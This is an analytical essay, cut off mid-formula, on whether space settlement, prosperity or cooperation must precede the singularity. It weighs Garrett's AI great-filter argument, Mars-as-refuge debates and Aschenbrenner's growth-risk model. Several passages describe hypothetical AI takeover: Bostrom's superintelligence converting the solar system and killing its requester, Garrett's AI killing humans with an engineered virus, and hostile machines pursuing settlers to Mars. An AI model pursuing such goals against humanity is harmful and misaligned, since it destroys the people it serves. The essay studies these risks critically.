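# Whether Space Settlement, Higher Living Standards or Cooperation Must Come Before the Singularity

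## What the claim says, and three meanings of "requires"

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which machines surpass human intelligence and technology changes too fast for people to follow or predict. Some people who expect it think humanity must first reach a milestone, such as a space settlement that could survive without supplies from Earth, higher living standards across the world, or reliable cooperation between countries. Others want the machines to come first, because they would make the milestones easier to reach. A third view is that the singularity's date does not depend on any such milestone.

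The statistician I. J. Good set out the core idea before the word "singularity" had its present meaning. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of an "ultraintelligent machine", defined as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. The result would be an "intelligence explosion", a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems at an accelerating rate, leaving human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

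A better designer leads to an explosion only if the gains don't shrink too quickly from one round of redesign to the next, and Good's definition alone does not guarantee this. For example, if the first round brings a gain of g and each later round brings half the gain of the one before, the total is g + g/2 + g/4 and so on, which never exceeds 2g.

Good's machine is now called a superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every cognitive task. Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) describes a hard takeoff as a swift and radical rupture in history and equates it with the intelligence explosion. In a soft takeoff, progress is incremental and produces relatively stable machines that do not go through exponential cycles of self-improvement.

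In *Technological Singularity*, a talk at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vinge (1993) applied the word "singularity" to all this. John von Neumann had already spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human affairs, but Vinge thought von Neumann meant ordinary progress, only faster. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence essential, because without it the world would get more technical riches than it could properly absorb. Besides AI research, he thought this intelligence could come from large computer networks that "wake up", people merging closely with their computers, or biological improvements to the human brain. He expected a break with the past by analogy with the difference between humans and animals. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection works, while humans can run what-ifs in their heads and so solve many problems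 thousands of times faster. Machines that ran what-ifs much faster still would be ahead of humans by a comparable margin.

Good's proviso about docility points to the problem researchers now call alignment, which is making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend. In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Bostrom (2002) imagined a superintelligence that kills without malice, because it has a badly chosen goal and the power to act on it. Someone asks it to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked.

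### The chain from prosperity to the singularity

In the most ambitious version of the claim, prosperity makes cooperation possible, cooperation makes space settlement possible, and only after that can the singularity come. Each link has some intuitive appeal. People who are not fighting over necessities can afford to compromise. A self-sustaining settlement would take decades of spending, which is hard to keep up during an arms race. And a civilisation on a single planet might run short of the energy and materials that superintelligence needs.

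This chain combines claims that appear separately. *What is the Singularity?* (Enrique, 2025), a thread on the online discussion board Philosophy Forum, lists 41 steps in the growth of civilisation, from climate and the overpopulation of early hominins through language, religion, farming, empires and universities to the present. Step 35 resembles the first link: stronger and more adaptive economies encourage institutions to reform in favour of compromise, until cooperation and tolerance become a daily habit in some parts of society. A few steps later, governments turn to propaganda and surveillance, and citizens split into polarised factions. So in Enrique's account, prosperity can produce cooperation, which can later weaken.

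The thread also uses "singularity" in a different sense. Enrique means an optimal state of "precognition", a collective ability to perceive past and future, which has little to do with machines outthinking people. Enrique believes the means for it already exist and places space exploration after it. The 41 steps are assertions about history without data, and the theory of precognition has no support in known physics. At most, the thread illustrates how someone might come to believe the first link.

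Another post on the same forum, *Is technological ascendancy an impossibility for human kind?*, comes closer to the last link. It argues that "technological ascendancy" depends on raw resources and energy, that Earth has a limited supply of both, and that colonising space is therefore necessary. Whether this bears on the singularity depends on how much of Earth's supply a superintelligence would use up, since a limited supply may still be enough. Vinge put the singularity before space settlement, observing that science-fiction writers had once thought of galactic empires as posthuman, and that by 1993 even interplanetary ones seemed likely to come after the singularity.

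"Makes possible" in the chain means that each stage is necessary for the next but not sufficient. A rich world could still quarrel, and settling Mars would not by itself produce a superintelligence. If there is no singularity without settlement, no settlement without cooperation and no cooperation without prosperity, then there is no singularity without prosperity. This argument works only if all three links hold, so someone who is 80 percent sure of each, and treats them as independent, should be only about 51 percent sure of the chain (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

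The last link, that the singularity requires space settlement, is the easiest to challenge. If a company can build superintelligence in data centres on Earth, settlement is unnecessary, and so are prosperity and cooperation as steps towards it. Prosperity and cooperation might still matter for other reasons, since AI research might need a rich economy to pay for it, or it might be reckless to go ahead without a treaty. But those are separate arguments, and a writer can defend any one milestone without defending the whole chain.

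### Three readings of "requires"

"The singularity requires a settlement on Mars" can mean at least three things, and people slide between them easily.

1. The causal requirement: the singularity cannot happen until the settlement exists.
2. The normative requirement: people should not bring the singularity about until the settlement exists.
3. The predictive requirement: the settlement will in fact come first, so an empty Mars is evidence that the singularity is not close.

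Take the normative requirement on its own. Suppose that several companies can build superintelligence with the chips and power stations they already have, and will do so within five years. Nobody will be living on Mars by then, so the causal and predictive claims are both false. It could still be true that the companies ought to wait, if a self-sustaining town on Mars would give humanity a real chance of surviving a disaster on Earth. (Whether Mars is far enough from a hostile superintelligence is another matter.)

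Now suppose that rockets improve quickly and AI research gets stuck for decades. The town on Mars becomes self-sustaining in 2060, and superintelligence arrives in 2090 in a laboratory that uses nothing from Mars. Suppose also that the town would be no safer than Earth if the machines turned hostile, so there was never a reason to wait for it. Only the predictive claim is true here. Cancelling the Mars programme would not have delayed the singularity, but anyone who knew the order in advance could have looked at an empty Mars in 2050 and correctly concluded that the singularity was not close.

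The causal claim is harder to isolate. Suppose superintelligence needs a material that only a permanent town on Mars could supply, and that the town would again offer no protection. There is then no moral reason to want the town first, so the normative claim is false. The predictive claim can also be false. If the town is never built, the singularity never happens either, and the forecast that the settlement would come first is wrong. The weaker forecast that there will be no singularity before there is a settlement still holds. The causal claim therefore nearly implies the predictive claim, which itself implies nothing about causes.

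Each reading calls for different evidence. The causal claim depends on facts about engineering and economics, namely what AI development consumes and whether Earth can supply it. Building a single superintelligence while Mars is empty would refute the causal claim but not the normative one, since people do things they ought not to do. Judging the normative claim takes estimates of how much a settlement would improve humanity's chances and how much would be lost through delay. It also takes a view about whose losses count, which data about launch costs cannot settle.

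The predictive claim depends on forecasts of two technologies, and such forecasts have a mixed record. Good thought someone would more likely than not build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, but nobody did. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and that period has not ended.

Vinge is also a real example of someone who wanted one thing and expected another. He wrote that he would be more comfortable if the singularity were a thousand years away instead of twenty. Yet he thought that if it can happen it will, because competition would drive people towards it even if every government feared it. An argument that the world is not ready would hardly have changed his predicted date, since he could have agreed with it. The reverse mistake is to hear that superintelligence is technically close and conclude that there is no case for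 waiting.

### Terms for risk and for the order of technologies

Most normative arguments depend on existential risk. Bostrom defined this as a risk whose bad outcome would either wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He sorted risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. A fatal car crash affects one person, who cannot recover, and an existential risk is the equivalent for humanity as a whole. A severe global recession does not qualify, because humanity could recover from it.

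Because the definition includes the loss of potential, Bostrom counted a permanent halt in technological development as an existential disaster, even if people go on living. A rule that the singularity must wait for a milestone could therefore lead to such a disaster if humanity never reaches the milestone.

Two further terms separate the danger of waiting from the danger of going ahead. A state risk accumulates for as long as the world stays in a vulnerable condition, as the yearly risk of nuclear war does. A transition risk arises once, during a change such as the development of the first superintelligence. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, which can illustrate both terms. The untreated illness is a state risk because each month of waiting adds to the chance of dying. The operation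 is a transition risk because the patient faces it once. Waiting does not automatically change that risk, but if the surgeons are getting better, that would be a good reason to wait.

EA Forum's *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry that uses Bostrom's older name for transition risk, gives a larger-scale example. If nobody can deflect asteroids, a large one is more likely to hit Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A constant risk of 0.1 percent a year comes to about 9.5 percent over a century. The entry concludes that there is some reason to end a state risk as soon as possible, whereas a transition risk creates no general presumption for or against delay. Every milestone takes time to reach, so waiting for one means accepting more state risk in the hope of a safer transition. *a simple model of agi deployment risk*, a post on the same forum, uses that tradeoff to calculate when to deploy a superintelligent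 system.

Bostrom uses "differential technological development" to mean slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. For example, a vaccine might be ready before anyone can make the biological weapon it protects against. Recommending this strategy assumes that somebody can influence the order in which technologies arrive.

The technological completion conjecture does not rule that out. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) defines the conjecture as the claim that if scientific and technological effort does not effectively cease, then all important basic capabilities that some possible technology could provide will eventually be obtained. This could be false, for instance if some capability is physically possible but too difficult to reach however long people try. Even if it is true, it leaves open when each capability arrives and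 in what order, and Bostrom noted that the results may depend on that order.

### Where the milestones stand in late 2026

Humanity has not reached any of the three. Everyone who has lived off Earth has depended on supplies from the ground, and no binding international agreement governs the building of superintelligence. Living standards are a matter of degree. The World Bank (2026) estimated in September that 824 million people, about one in ten, lived in extreme poverty in 2024. A newer World Bank report, summarised on 28 November in Crónica Viva's *Banco Mundial* (2026), puts the number of people living on less than $3 a day at 811 million. The extreme poverty rate has fallen from about 60 percent in 1950, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*, but it has not moved since 2019. Crónica Viva reports that if economies keep growing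 as they did from 2015 to 2024, both the rate and the number of extremely poor people will be higher in 2030 than today. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, global consumption has risen 70 percent since 1990 with little improvement for people in extreme poverty. How far off this milestone is depends on the income threshold one uses. Nine people in ten live on more than $3 a day, but 3.7 billion, nearly half of humanity, live on less than $8.30.

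## The case for settling space first

Astronomers have looked for signs of other civilisations for about 60 years and found none. In *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, Garrett (2024) explains this by proposing that civilisations tend to build superintelligence before they settle a second planet, and that it destroys them. The "great filter" of the title is a hypothetical barrier that keeps nearly all life from spreading through the galaxy. Garrett, an astronomer at the University of Manchester, concludes that humanity should regulate AI and hurry to live on more than one planet. He expects superintelligence to arrive well before a settlement and considers that order dangerous. This view is close to the normative requirement, though he never quite says that superintelligence must wait for a settlement.

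### Garrett's premises

The argument starts from Garrett's view that machines could surpass human intelligence within a few decades, while a self-sustaining space settlement may take many decades or even centuries. AI research depends mostly on computing, so it speeds up as processors improve and data accumulate. Energy and materials limit space travel, and nobody has solved the medical and logistical problems of living off Earth.

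Garrett goes a little far when he writes that AI can in theory improve itself almost without physical constraints. It needs chips and electricity, and *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (Ivliev, 2026) lists several companies that plan data centres in orbit. Still, the gap between the pace of AI and the pace of space settlement looks real. Elon Musk, who founded the rocket company SpaceX, has suggested that a million people may live on Mars by 2050 (Falk, 2025, *Book Review*). But the philosopher Joseph Gottlieb (2023), in *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, cites an estimate that building a Martian colony that could feed a million people would take at least a hundred years.

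Garrett's next premise is that advanced AI is likely to be fatal to a civilisation on one planet, and he describes two ways this could happen. Before superintelligence exists, rival groups may turn AI into a weapon, and automated decisions could escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys both people and machines. Later, a superintelligence might see people as a nuisance because they use so much energy and space, and kill them with an engineered virus. Garrett doesn't estimate the probability of either, which weakens his argument, because he can explain an empty galaxy only if disaster is close to certain for almost every civilisation. A reader who thinks alignment is hard but solvable could accept everything he writes about rockets and still reject his conclusion.

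A single disaster could end a civilisation that lives on only one planet. If people live on several widely separated worlds, a disaster may spare some of them, and the survivors can learn from it. Garrett adds that researchers could use isolated worlds to study advanced AI without putting all of humanity at risk.

The test beds are less useful than they sound. Researchers on Mars would want to send their results to Earth, and a radio link that carries results can also carry software. A laboratory on Earth can isolate its systems by disconnecting its network cables, for far less money. The companies that are furthest ahead would also have to agree to move their riskiest work to another planet while their competitors stayed on Earth. Garrett himself expects countries to bend any rules on AI, and calls regulation very difficult, if not impossible.

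This pessimism causes trouble for his practical advice too. If superintelligence is a few decades away and a settlement is a century away, then speeding up the rockets by twenty years leaves the order unchanged. Somebody also has to slow AI down, and if they can do that, they may be able to use the extra time to make AI safe on Earth. (Garrett also expects AI to be a key tool for settling space, which pulls towards the opposite order.)

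### What an empty sky can tell us

To connect the argument to astronomy, Garrett uses the Drake equation, which estimates how many civilisations in the galaxy are sending out radio signals at any one time:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × ft × L

Here R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the fraction of stars with planets, and ne is the average number of suitable planets around each of those stars. The term fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, fi is the fraction of those on which intelligence evolves, and ft is the fraction of those that develop advanced technology. L is the number of years a civilisation transmits.

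Astronomers know the first three terms fairly well, and their product is about 0.1, but nobody knows the next three. Garrett optimistically assumes that their product is also 0.1, which gives N ≈ 0.01 L. This means one new civilisation starts transmitting somewhere in the galaxy every hundred years. If AI then destroys each one after 100 to 200 years, the galaxy holds only one or two at a time, and we could be the only one now.

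The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that Garrett's scenario is compatible with the silence. He took L from that scenario, in which AI ends a civilisation before it can spread, rather than from measurement. A nuclear war without AI would give the same L, and so would a peaceful civilisation's switch from radio to something harder to detect.

The optimistic 0.1 matters as well. According to Garrett, biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. If the product of the three unknown fractions is one in a million, then N is 0.0000001 L. Even if civilisations transmit for a million years, the galaxy would contain an average of only 0.1 of them at any time, so the sky would be silent without any disaster having cut civilisations short.

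Astronomers also haven't searched the radio sky thoroughly enough to distinguish a short L from a moderately long one. If civilisations lasted 10,000 years, Garrett's formula would give 100 of them in the whole galaxy. He notes that radio leakage like Earth's would be extremely hard to detect even from nearby stars, and that today's large telescopes cover only a small patch of sky at a time. Astronomers could easily have missed 100 civilisations, so their failure to find any is only weak evidence that there are one or two rather than 100.

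A further objection comes from the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about aliens, "Where is everybody?" A superintelligence that killed its makers would still exist. It would need no air or food and could wait out long journeys, so it should be better at crossing the galaxy than they were. Ivliev calculates that a 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 percent of the speed of light would cross the galaxy's disc in about ten million years, roughly a thousandth of the galaxy's age. The probe's kinetic energy would be about what a one-gigawatt power station produces in half a day. If such superintelligences were common, some should have reached us by now, so a filter made of AI does not explain why we see no alien AI.

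Garrett agrees that a machine civilisation would be well adapted to space, and he takes the absence of galaxy-spanning civilisations as further evidence of a filter. This inference holds only if the machines usually die along with their makers, as they would in the nuclear war he describes but not after the engineered virus. The absence could also have other explanations. Ivliev discusses Sergey Popov's proposal that rational AI would see no point in large-scale expansion. Ivliev disagrees, and thinks that machine civilisations would expand, though quietly, and that probably none has arisen close enough to reach us.

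A machine that can cross the galaxy can also cross the solar system, so the town on Mars would be in danger too. If AI instead tends to destroy itself along with its makers, the town has a much better chance of outliving both.

### The older argument from insurance

People were arguing for a second home for humanity long before anyone worried much about AI. The science writer G. Harry Stine warned in 1978 that a species on one planet could die out in any of several cosmic disasters. The Space Review's *The civilization survival scale* quotes Stephen Hawking as saying in 2010 that humanity "shouldn't have all its eggs in one basket, or on one planet". Musk often makes the same case and talks of a "back up" planet.

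Gottlieb sets the idea out as a step-by-step argument. To cause extinction, a disaster has to reach every pocket of humanity. It is much less likely to do so if the pockets are independent, meaning that a disaster in one does not necessarily cause a disaster in the others. Space settlement would make the pockets independent, and so would make extinction much less likely. The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that settlement would make the pockets independent, since they can be independent for one kind of disaster and not for another.

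The Space Review supports the argument with evolutionary biology. Animals that can live in many habitats, such as coyotes, are less likely to go extinct, and the human genome records two near-extinctions that happened before our species spread beyond Africa. This is decent evidence that spreading out protects a species from droughts and volcanoes, but little evidence that it would protect people from an enemy that could build rockets and follow them.

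"Insurance" is also a slightly misleading word, because insurance usually pays the person who suffers the loss. If everyone on Earth dies, the town on Mars does nothing for them. Its value lies in the survivors and their possible descendants. That value is enormous on an impersonal view, which counts lives that may or may not come to exist. On a person-affecting view, which counts only effects on people who already exist, the town helps the few who live there and may comfort everyone else.

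The settlement must also be able to survive without Earth. The National Space Society's *NSS Roadmap to Space Settlement Milestone 31* describes two ways this could happen. Over the long term, settlements might become so numerous that they could cope if Earth disappeared, or founders might design a few for survival from the start. Such a settlement would have to make its own essentials and the equipment that produces them. The society, which campaigns for space settlement and lists AI among the dangers, proposes testing a settlement by stopping its supplies to see whether the people could carry on indefinitely. It acknowledges that nobody knows how many people it takes to keep a technological civilisation going, and that a survival settlement has no obvious way to earn money.

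The money for settling Mars might also reduce existential risk more if people spent it elsewhere. A sealed shelter on Earth would protect people from some pandemics and would be easier to supply with air than a Mars settlement. Gottlieb answers that launch costs are falling, with SpaceX aiming for $10 per kilogram, compared with $54,500 on NASA's space shuttle. He adds that space settlement inspires people, so much of its funding would not come out of the budget for reducing existential risk. Both points weaken this objection, but neither shows that a Mars settlement would reduce risk more than a shelter on Earth for the same money.

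### Would the disaster follow people to Mars?

According to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* (Isaacson, 2023), Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, at a conference in 2012. Hassabis later visited Musk's rocket factory, and *The Control Key*, another printing of Isaacson's account, describes their talk in the canteen. Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation, and Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats.

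In the New York Times version, which Gizmodo retells, Hassabis replied more sharply that the plan would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow people to Mars and destroy them there too. Musk had no answer, and soon afterwards he invested in DeepMind. The investor Peter Thiel tells a similar story in UnHerd (2025), and adds that Musk stopped believing in Mars as a refuge in 2024. But Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, had already reported him saying that Mars would be a poor escape from hostile AI, because the catastrophe would probably follow. In May 2025 Musk was still telling Fox News that settling Mars was essential to civilisation's long-term survival. He can hold both opinions, since Mars may be a good refuge from an asteroid even if hostile AI could reach it.

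For the same cost, a self-sustaining town on Mars could remove most of the extinction risk from a hazard or very little of it, depending on how likely the town is to die out when Earth does. Suppose a hazard has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on Earth. If nobody lives anywhere else, the chance of extinction is also 10 percent. With the town, the chance of extinction is 10 percent multiplied by the chance that the town dies out when Earth does. If that second chance is 5 percent, the extinction risk falls to 0.5 percent, a 95 percent reduction. If it is 90 percent, the extinction risk falls only to 9 percent, a 10 percent reduction.

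For asteroids, 5 percent is probably too high. A large impact on Earth doesn't make one on Mars more likely, and two in quick succession would be extremely unlikely. But this holds only for a town that can survive without Earth. If the town imports its spare parts, its people die a few years after everyone on Earth does, and the figure is close to 100 percent whatever the hazard. A partly independent town might still help in a milder disaster, if it could outlast a nuclear winter and then send people back.

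The figure for engineered pandemics is harder to estimate. The trip to Mars works as a quarantine. The probe Mariner 7 took 128 days to get there in 1969, and on a voyage that long most infections would become apparent before landing. After an accidental release on Earth, the town could turn ships away, so something near 5 percent seems reasonable. But a group that wanted to kill everyone could send the pathogen ahead of the outbreak, or design one with a very long incubation period, and then the figure might be anywhere up to 90 percent.

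For hostile superintelligence, 90 percent is the better estimate. The philosopher Toby Ord wrote that some risks, including unaligned AI, are "almost completely correlated" across planets. By the time it attacked Mars, such a machine would have defeated billions of people on Earth, where humans survive most easily. The settlers would be few, and a fault in their air supply could kill them all. If the settlement's computers accepted messages from Earth, the machine might not need a spacecraft to attack them.

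*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a post on the EA Forum, challenges this on the grounds that a message does harm only if somebody receives it, and some groups would go into space to get away from everyone else. With ten settlements in the solar system, at least one might cut off contact and enforce the ban, perhaps with a superintelligence of its own. A commenter replied that a killer probe could attack a settlement that receives no messages, and that today's spacecraft can reach Pluto in about ten years. The author doubted that a machine would have any motive to attack isolated settlers so far away.

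That might be true of some machines, but one that ignored a hermit colony near Pluto might also ignore a remote island on Earth, where people could survive without a space programme. A machine whose goal was to use all the matter in the solar system for its calculations, like the one Bostrom imagined, would have a reason to attack both. Distance helps most if the machine would take nearby resources but not go to the trouble of collecting distant ones, which is possible but a narrow set of circumstances to rely on.

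Suppose Earth's 10 percent risk consists of 1 percent from asteroids and 9 percent from hostile superintelligence. If the town on Mars has a 5 percent chance of being lost too in an asteroid disaster and a 90 percent chance in a superintelligence disaster, it lowers the total risk from 10 percent to 8.15 percent. If asteroids accounted for 9 percent and superintelligence for 1 percent, the total would fall to 1.35 percent. People who think AI is the main danger, as Garrett does, should therefore expect less from Mars than people who worry mostly about asteroids. The exception is a disaster that AI causes without becoming superintelligent, such as the nuclear war Garrett discusses, which a distant town might well escape.

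### Thorstad and the time of perils

Some advocates think settling space would do more than protect humanity against one disaster. In their view, humanity is passing through a "time of perils", a period of high existential risk that will end once people live on many worlds. Humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how long this period lasts. If the risk is 20 percent per century and never falls, humanity has about an 11 percent chance of lasting ten centuries. If the risk drops to almost nothing after two centuries, the chance is about 64 percent, and a very long future may follow.

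The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that settlement would lower existential risk so much. Settlement protects people mainly from natural disasters, which are a tiny part of the risk that worries most pessimists. Ord put the total existential risk over the next hundred years at one in six, and the natural part at one in ten thousand. If settlement removed only the natural part, the total would fall from 16.67 percent to 16.66 percent. Thorstad accepts that people spread over many star systems might have years of warning before a disaster reached them, but he expects spreading that far to take many thousands of years.

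*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that even if most settlements perished, a few isolated survivors, or "hermits", could be enough for a long future. For that to happen soon, the solar system would need several self-sustaining settlements, with at least one beyond the reach of whatever destroyed the others. Humanity has not yet built any. Thorstad's figures depend on Ord's guesses, and someone who thinks AI is much less dangerous than Ord does will attribute a larger share of the risk to things that Mars can help with, but will also have less reason to hold back superintelligence until Mars is ready.

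### War between worlds

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that settling space would make humanity less safe. He compares the future solar system to the scattered islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". Anyone who can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Habitats where a single saboteur could kill everyone might turn into small police states. Settlers might also escape the rules that restrain dangerous technologies on Earth.

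Émile Torres drew on Deudney's ideas for a related argument, summarised in Nautilus in 2018. As people spread out, natural selection and technology would turn them into different species with different cultures, who would find it hard to understand or trust one another. Each group would arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would see the weapons as a threat. This "security dilemma" can lead to war even if everyone wants peace. A government on Earth can stop this escalation by acting as a referee, but it cannot police a planet 20 light-years away, because a message and its reply would take 40 years. Deterrence might also fail, because with so many possible attackers nobody could be sure whom to retaliate against.

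Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replies that Torres treats very different kinds of settlement as one. Within the solar system, messages take minutes or hours, and Ćirković calls the idea that a colony on Mars would lead to new species and deadly conflict unsupported and naive. Between the stars, defenders would have overwhelming advantages, and an attacker looking for resources could take them from billions of undefended stars. New kinds of people may appear on Earth anyway, and they could fight much more easily there. Preventing such diversity would require a repressive government, which Ćirković thinks could cause more suffering than the diversity itself.

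The point about distance is good. Gottlieb cites an analysis of past empires suggesting that a government can work if a one-way message takes no more than about three months, and messages reach Mars much faster than that. Ćirković is less convincing in another reply, where he expects beings who are no longer biological to lose the aggression that natural selection gave us. The security dilemma requires only uncertainty about what the neighbours will do, not aggression.

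Deudney's worry about asteroids still stands, because it applies within the solar system and does not depend on new species emerging. According to Ćirković, the traditional estimate for an asteroid impact that would wipe out humanity is about one in 100 million per year, or one in a million per century. If a space industry could deflect every natural asteroid but raised the chance of a deliberate impact of that size by two in a million per century, Earth would be in more danger from asteroids than it is today. Gottlieb answers that defenders based around the solar system could reach more asteroids, and sooner. Roy, a retired engineer who reviewed *Dark Skies*, finds many of its arguments flawed but agrees that advocates of settlement need an answer to the danger of one deranged person controlling an asteroid.

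The rules on dangerous technology matter most for the order of events. Deudney gives superintelligence as an example of what settlers might build once free of restraints. Gottlieb replies that settlers would know distance does not protect them, and that superintelligence will probably exist by then anyway. Someone who wants settlement to come first cannot use the second reply, because in their preferred order several distant and possibly independent societies exist before anyone has built a superintelligence. Every one of those societies would have to keep to the agreement not to build it carelessly, which is harder to secure than the same promise from the countries of one planet.

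### Spaceflight as inspiration

In Mindplex's *Should we still want biological space colonists?* (2025), Giulio Prisco argues for crewed spaceflight on grounds that do not depend on Mars being safe. He supports it even though he expects human-level AI soon and thinks conscious robots would make better colonists than people, since they need no food or air and can keep backup copies of what they know. Those views would seem to favor building the robots first and no longer paying for astronauts.

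Prisco retreats from this position for two reasons. The forecast about AI could be wrong, so it makes sense to start on space with existing technology. Crewed missions also inspire talented young people to become scientists and engineers, some of whom will speed up the development of human-level AI and superintelligence. Prisco therefore wants small outposts on the Moon and Mars while AI research continues. If the outposts are meant to inspire people, they don't need to be self-sustaining, and nobody has to delay superintelligence until they are.

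The evidence for this is thin. Prisco remembers being captivated by the Apollo missions as a child, and many engineers would say the same, but that does not show how many of them would have chosen another career without Apollo. If the effect is real, it is a problem for Garrett, because he wants people to live on other worlds before superintelligence arrives, and a space programme that sends its admirers into AI research would make it arrive sooner.

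## The case for raising living standards first

Economic growth, like an inspiring space programme, could speed up AI research, because a richer world can put more money and people into it. Those who want living standards to rise first still expect prosperity to do more good than harm. They make the normative claim that a world with more wealth, shared more equally, would handle superintelligence better than today's world.

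Prosperity might help because richer societies can spend more on safety, people who feel secure may be more tolerant and patient, and educated populations may govern themselves better.

### Spending, tolerance and education

A parent who can barely feed a family is unlikely to skip meals to slightly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, while a rich person could pay for the same protection and hardly notice. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls this change in priorities as people get richer a "pivot to safety". As evidence, it cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and a sharp rise in research on alternative energy.

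Health is an imperfect comparison because the people who pay for a medicine usually get the benefit, whereas protection against a hostile superintelligence would benefit everyone, including countries that paid nothing. The politician and economist Andrew Leigh discusses this problem in the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Each government can hope that others will pay, and companies have more to gain from dangerous capabilities than from safeguards, which also benefit their rivals.

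The countries that build the most advanced AI could already afford to spend much more on reducing existential risk, so a lack of wealth is not what holds them back. Leigh cites the economist Chad Jones, who estimated that reducing existential risk from AI could justify spending 1 percent of GDP a year even if future generations count for nothing, and above 8 percent in his baseline case. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, quote an estimate that the world spent about $100 million specifically on existential risk in 2020, though they think it is probably far too low. Even a figure a hundred times higher would be only about 0.01 percent of world output.

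The economist Benjamin Friedman argued in *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005) that rising living standards make people more tolerant. In his account, people judge how well they live by comparing themselves with their own past and with other people. When incomes stagnate, they can feel better off only by getting ahead of others. When most people are better off than they used to be, they worry less about whether others are gaining on them and become more willing to support fairness, democracy and minority rights. The American civil rights laws of the 1960s, for example, came during a long boom. Friedman acknowledged the Great Depression as an exception, since it brought generous reforms.

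A handful of episodes with one large exception is at best suggestive evidence for Friedman's theory. The theory also fits poorly with a milestone, because it is about growth rather than wealth. It holds that a rich country can turn intolerant if its incomes stop rising, so no income level would make the world permanently safe for superintelligence. The theory does give a good reason to care about equality, because if most of the gains go to people at the top, everyone else has little improvement to feel secure about.

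Supporters of education argue that informed voters would be better at judging a company's assurances about its AI and would elect governments that plan further ahead. That may be so, but good universities also train the people who build AI, and the United States and Russia have most of the world's nuclear weapons despite their well-educated populations.

### Cordeiro's staged goals

*Singularity Development Goals for 2045*, by the futurist José Luis Cordeiro, sets out a timetable that starts with poverty and ends with the singularity. It begins with the eight goals that the United Nations set for 2000 to 2015, which included halving the rate of extreme poverty. By his figures, the rate fell from 47 percent in 1990 to 14 percent in 2015. The timetable then moves to the UN's 17 goals for 2015 to 2030, the first of which is to end extreme poverty. For 2030 to 2045, Cordeiro proposes four goals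 of his own: lifespans that lengthen by more than a year every year, enhanced intelligence, material abundance, and settlements beyond Earth.

Cordeiro's targets for 2045 include an average income of $100,000 a year, a basic income paid by every country, and a self-sustaining Mars colony of at least a thousand people. But human-level AI is also a target for 2045, and productivity gains from AI would pay for the basic income. The poorest people would escape poverty before the singularity, and nearly everyone else would get rich along with it. Cordeiro does not ask AI companies to wait if the earlier goals are delayed, as the goal for 2030 almost certainly will be.

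### A model of growth and risk

Leopold Aschenbrenner turned the argument about safety spending into a mathematical model. Aschenbrenner (2019), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, presented a first draft, and Aschenbrenner (2020), in a revision with the same title, reached the same main conclusions. The model centres on the hazard rate δ, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe:

δ = k × C^ε ÷ H^β

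Here C is the world's total consumption, H is its total output of safety goods (anything from locks on nuclear weapons to laboratory protection), and k is a constant that sets the overall level of danger. A 1 percent rise in consumption raises the hazard by ε percent, and a 1 percent rise in safety output lowers it by β percent. If ε is larger than β, doubling both consumption and safety output raises the hazard. In Aschenbrenner's simulation ε is 0.4 and β is 0.3, so doubling both raises it by about 7 percent.

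Humanity's chance of surviving in the long run is e^(−X), where X is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. If the hazard stays at 0.1 percent a year forever, X is infinite and the chance is zero. Long-run survival therefore requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough to keep X finite.

Aschenbrenner expects wealth to bring the hazard down. The parameter γ measures how quickly additional consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose that people consume $20,000 a year and value another year of life at four times that, or $80,000. If γ is 1.5 and their consumption quadruples to $80,000, they value another year of life at ten times their consumption, or $800,000. They therefore move workers and scientists into safety work. The hazard rises at first and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Pollution has followed the same pattern in many countries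 as they grew richer.

The result depends on β, ε and γ. If β exceeds ε, the hazard falls even when society never raises the share of resources it devotes to safety. If ε is moderately larger than β, humanity can survive only if γ is above 1, which most empirical estimates support. If ε is much larger than β, safety research can never catch up and catastrophe is certain however fast the economy grows. Aschenbrenner considered that case "surprisingly possible".

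He then simulated a growth spurt, starting from a hazard of 0.1 percent a year. The population grows by 2 percent a year instead of 1 percent for 30 years, which speeds up the economy in this model. The hazard is higher for a long time afterwards than it would be without the spurt, but it peaks sooner, and the chance of long-run survival rises from 19.3 to 20.8 percent. A boom that leaves nobody permanently richer lowers the chance by about 0.17 percentage points, because it adds danger without bringing the safer period closer.

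The later version, with the economist Philip Trammell, has a different hazard function:

δ = k × A^α × x^β

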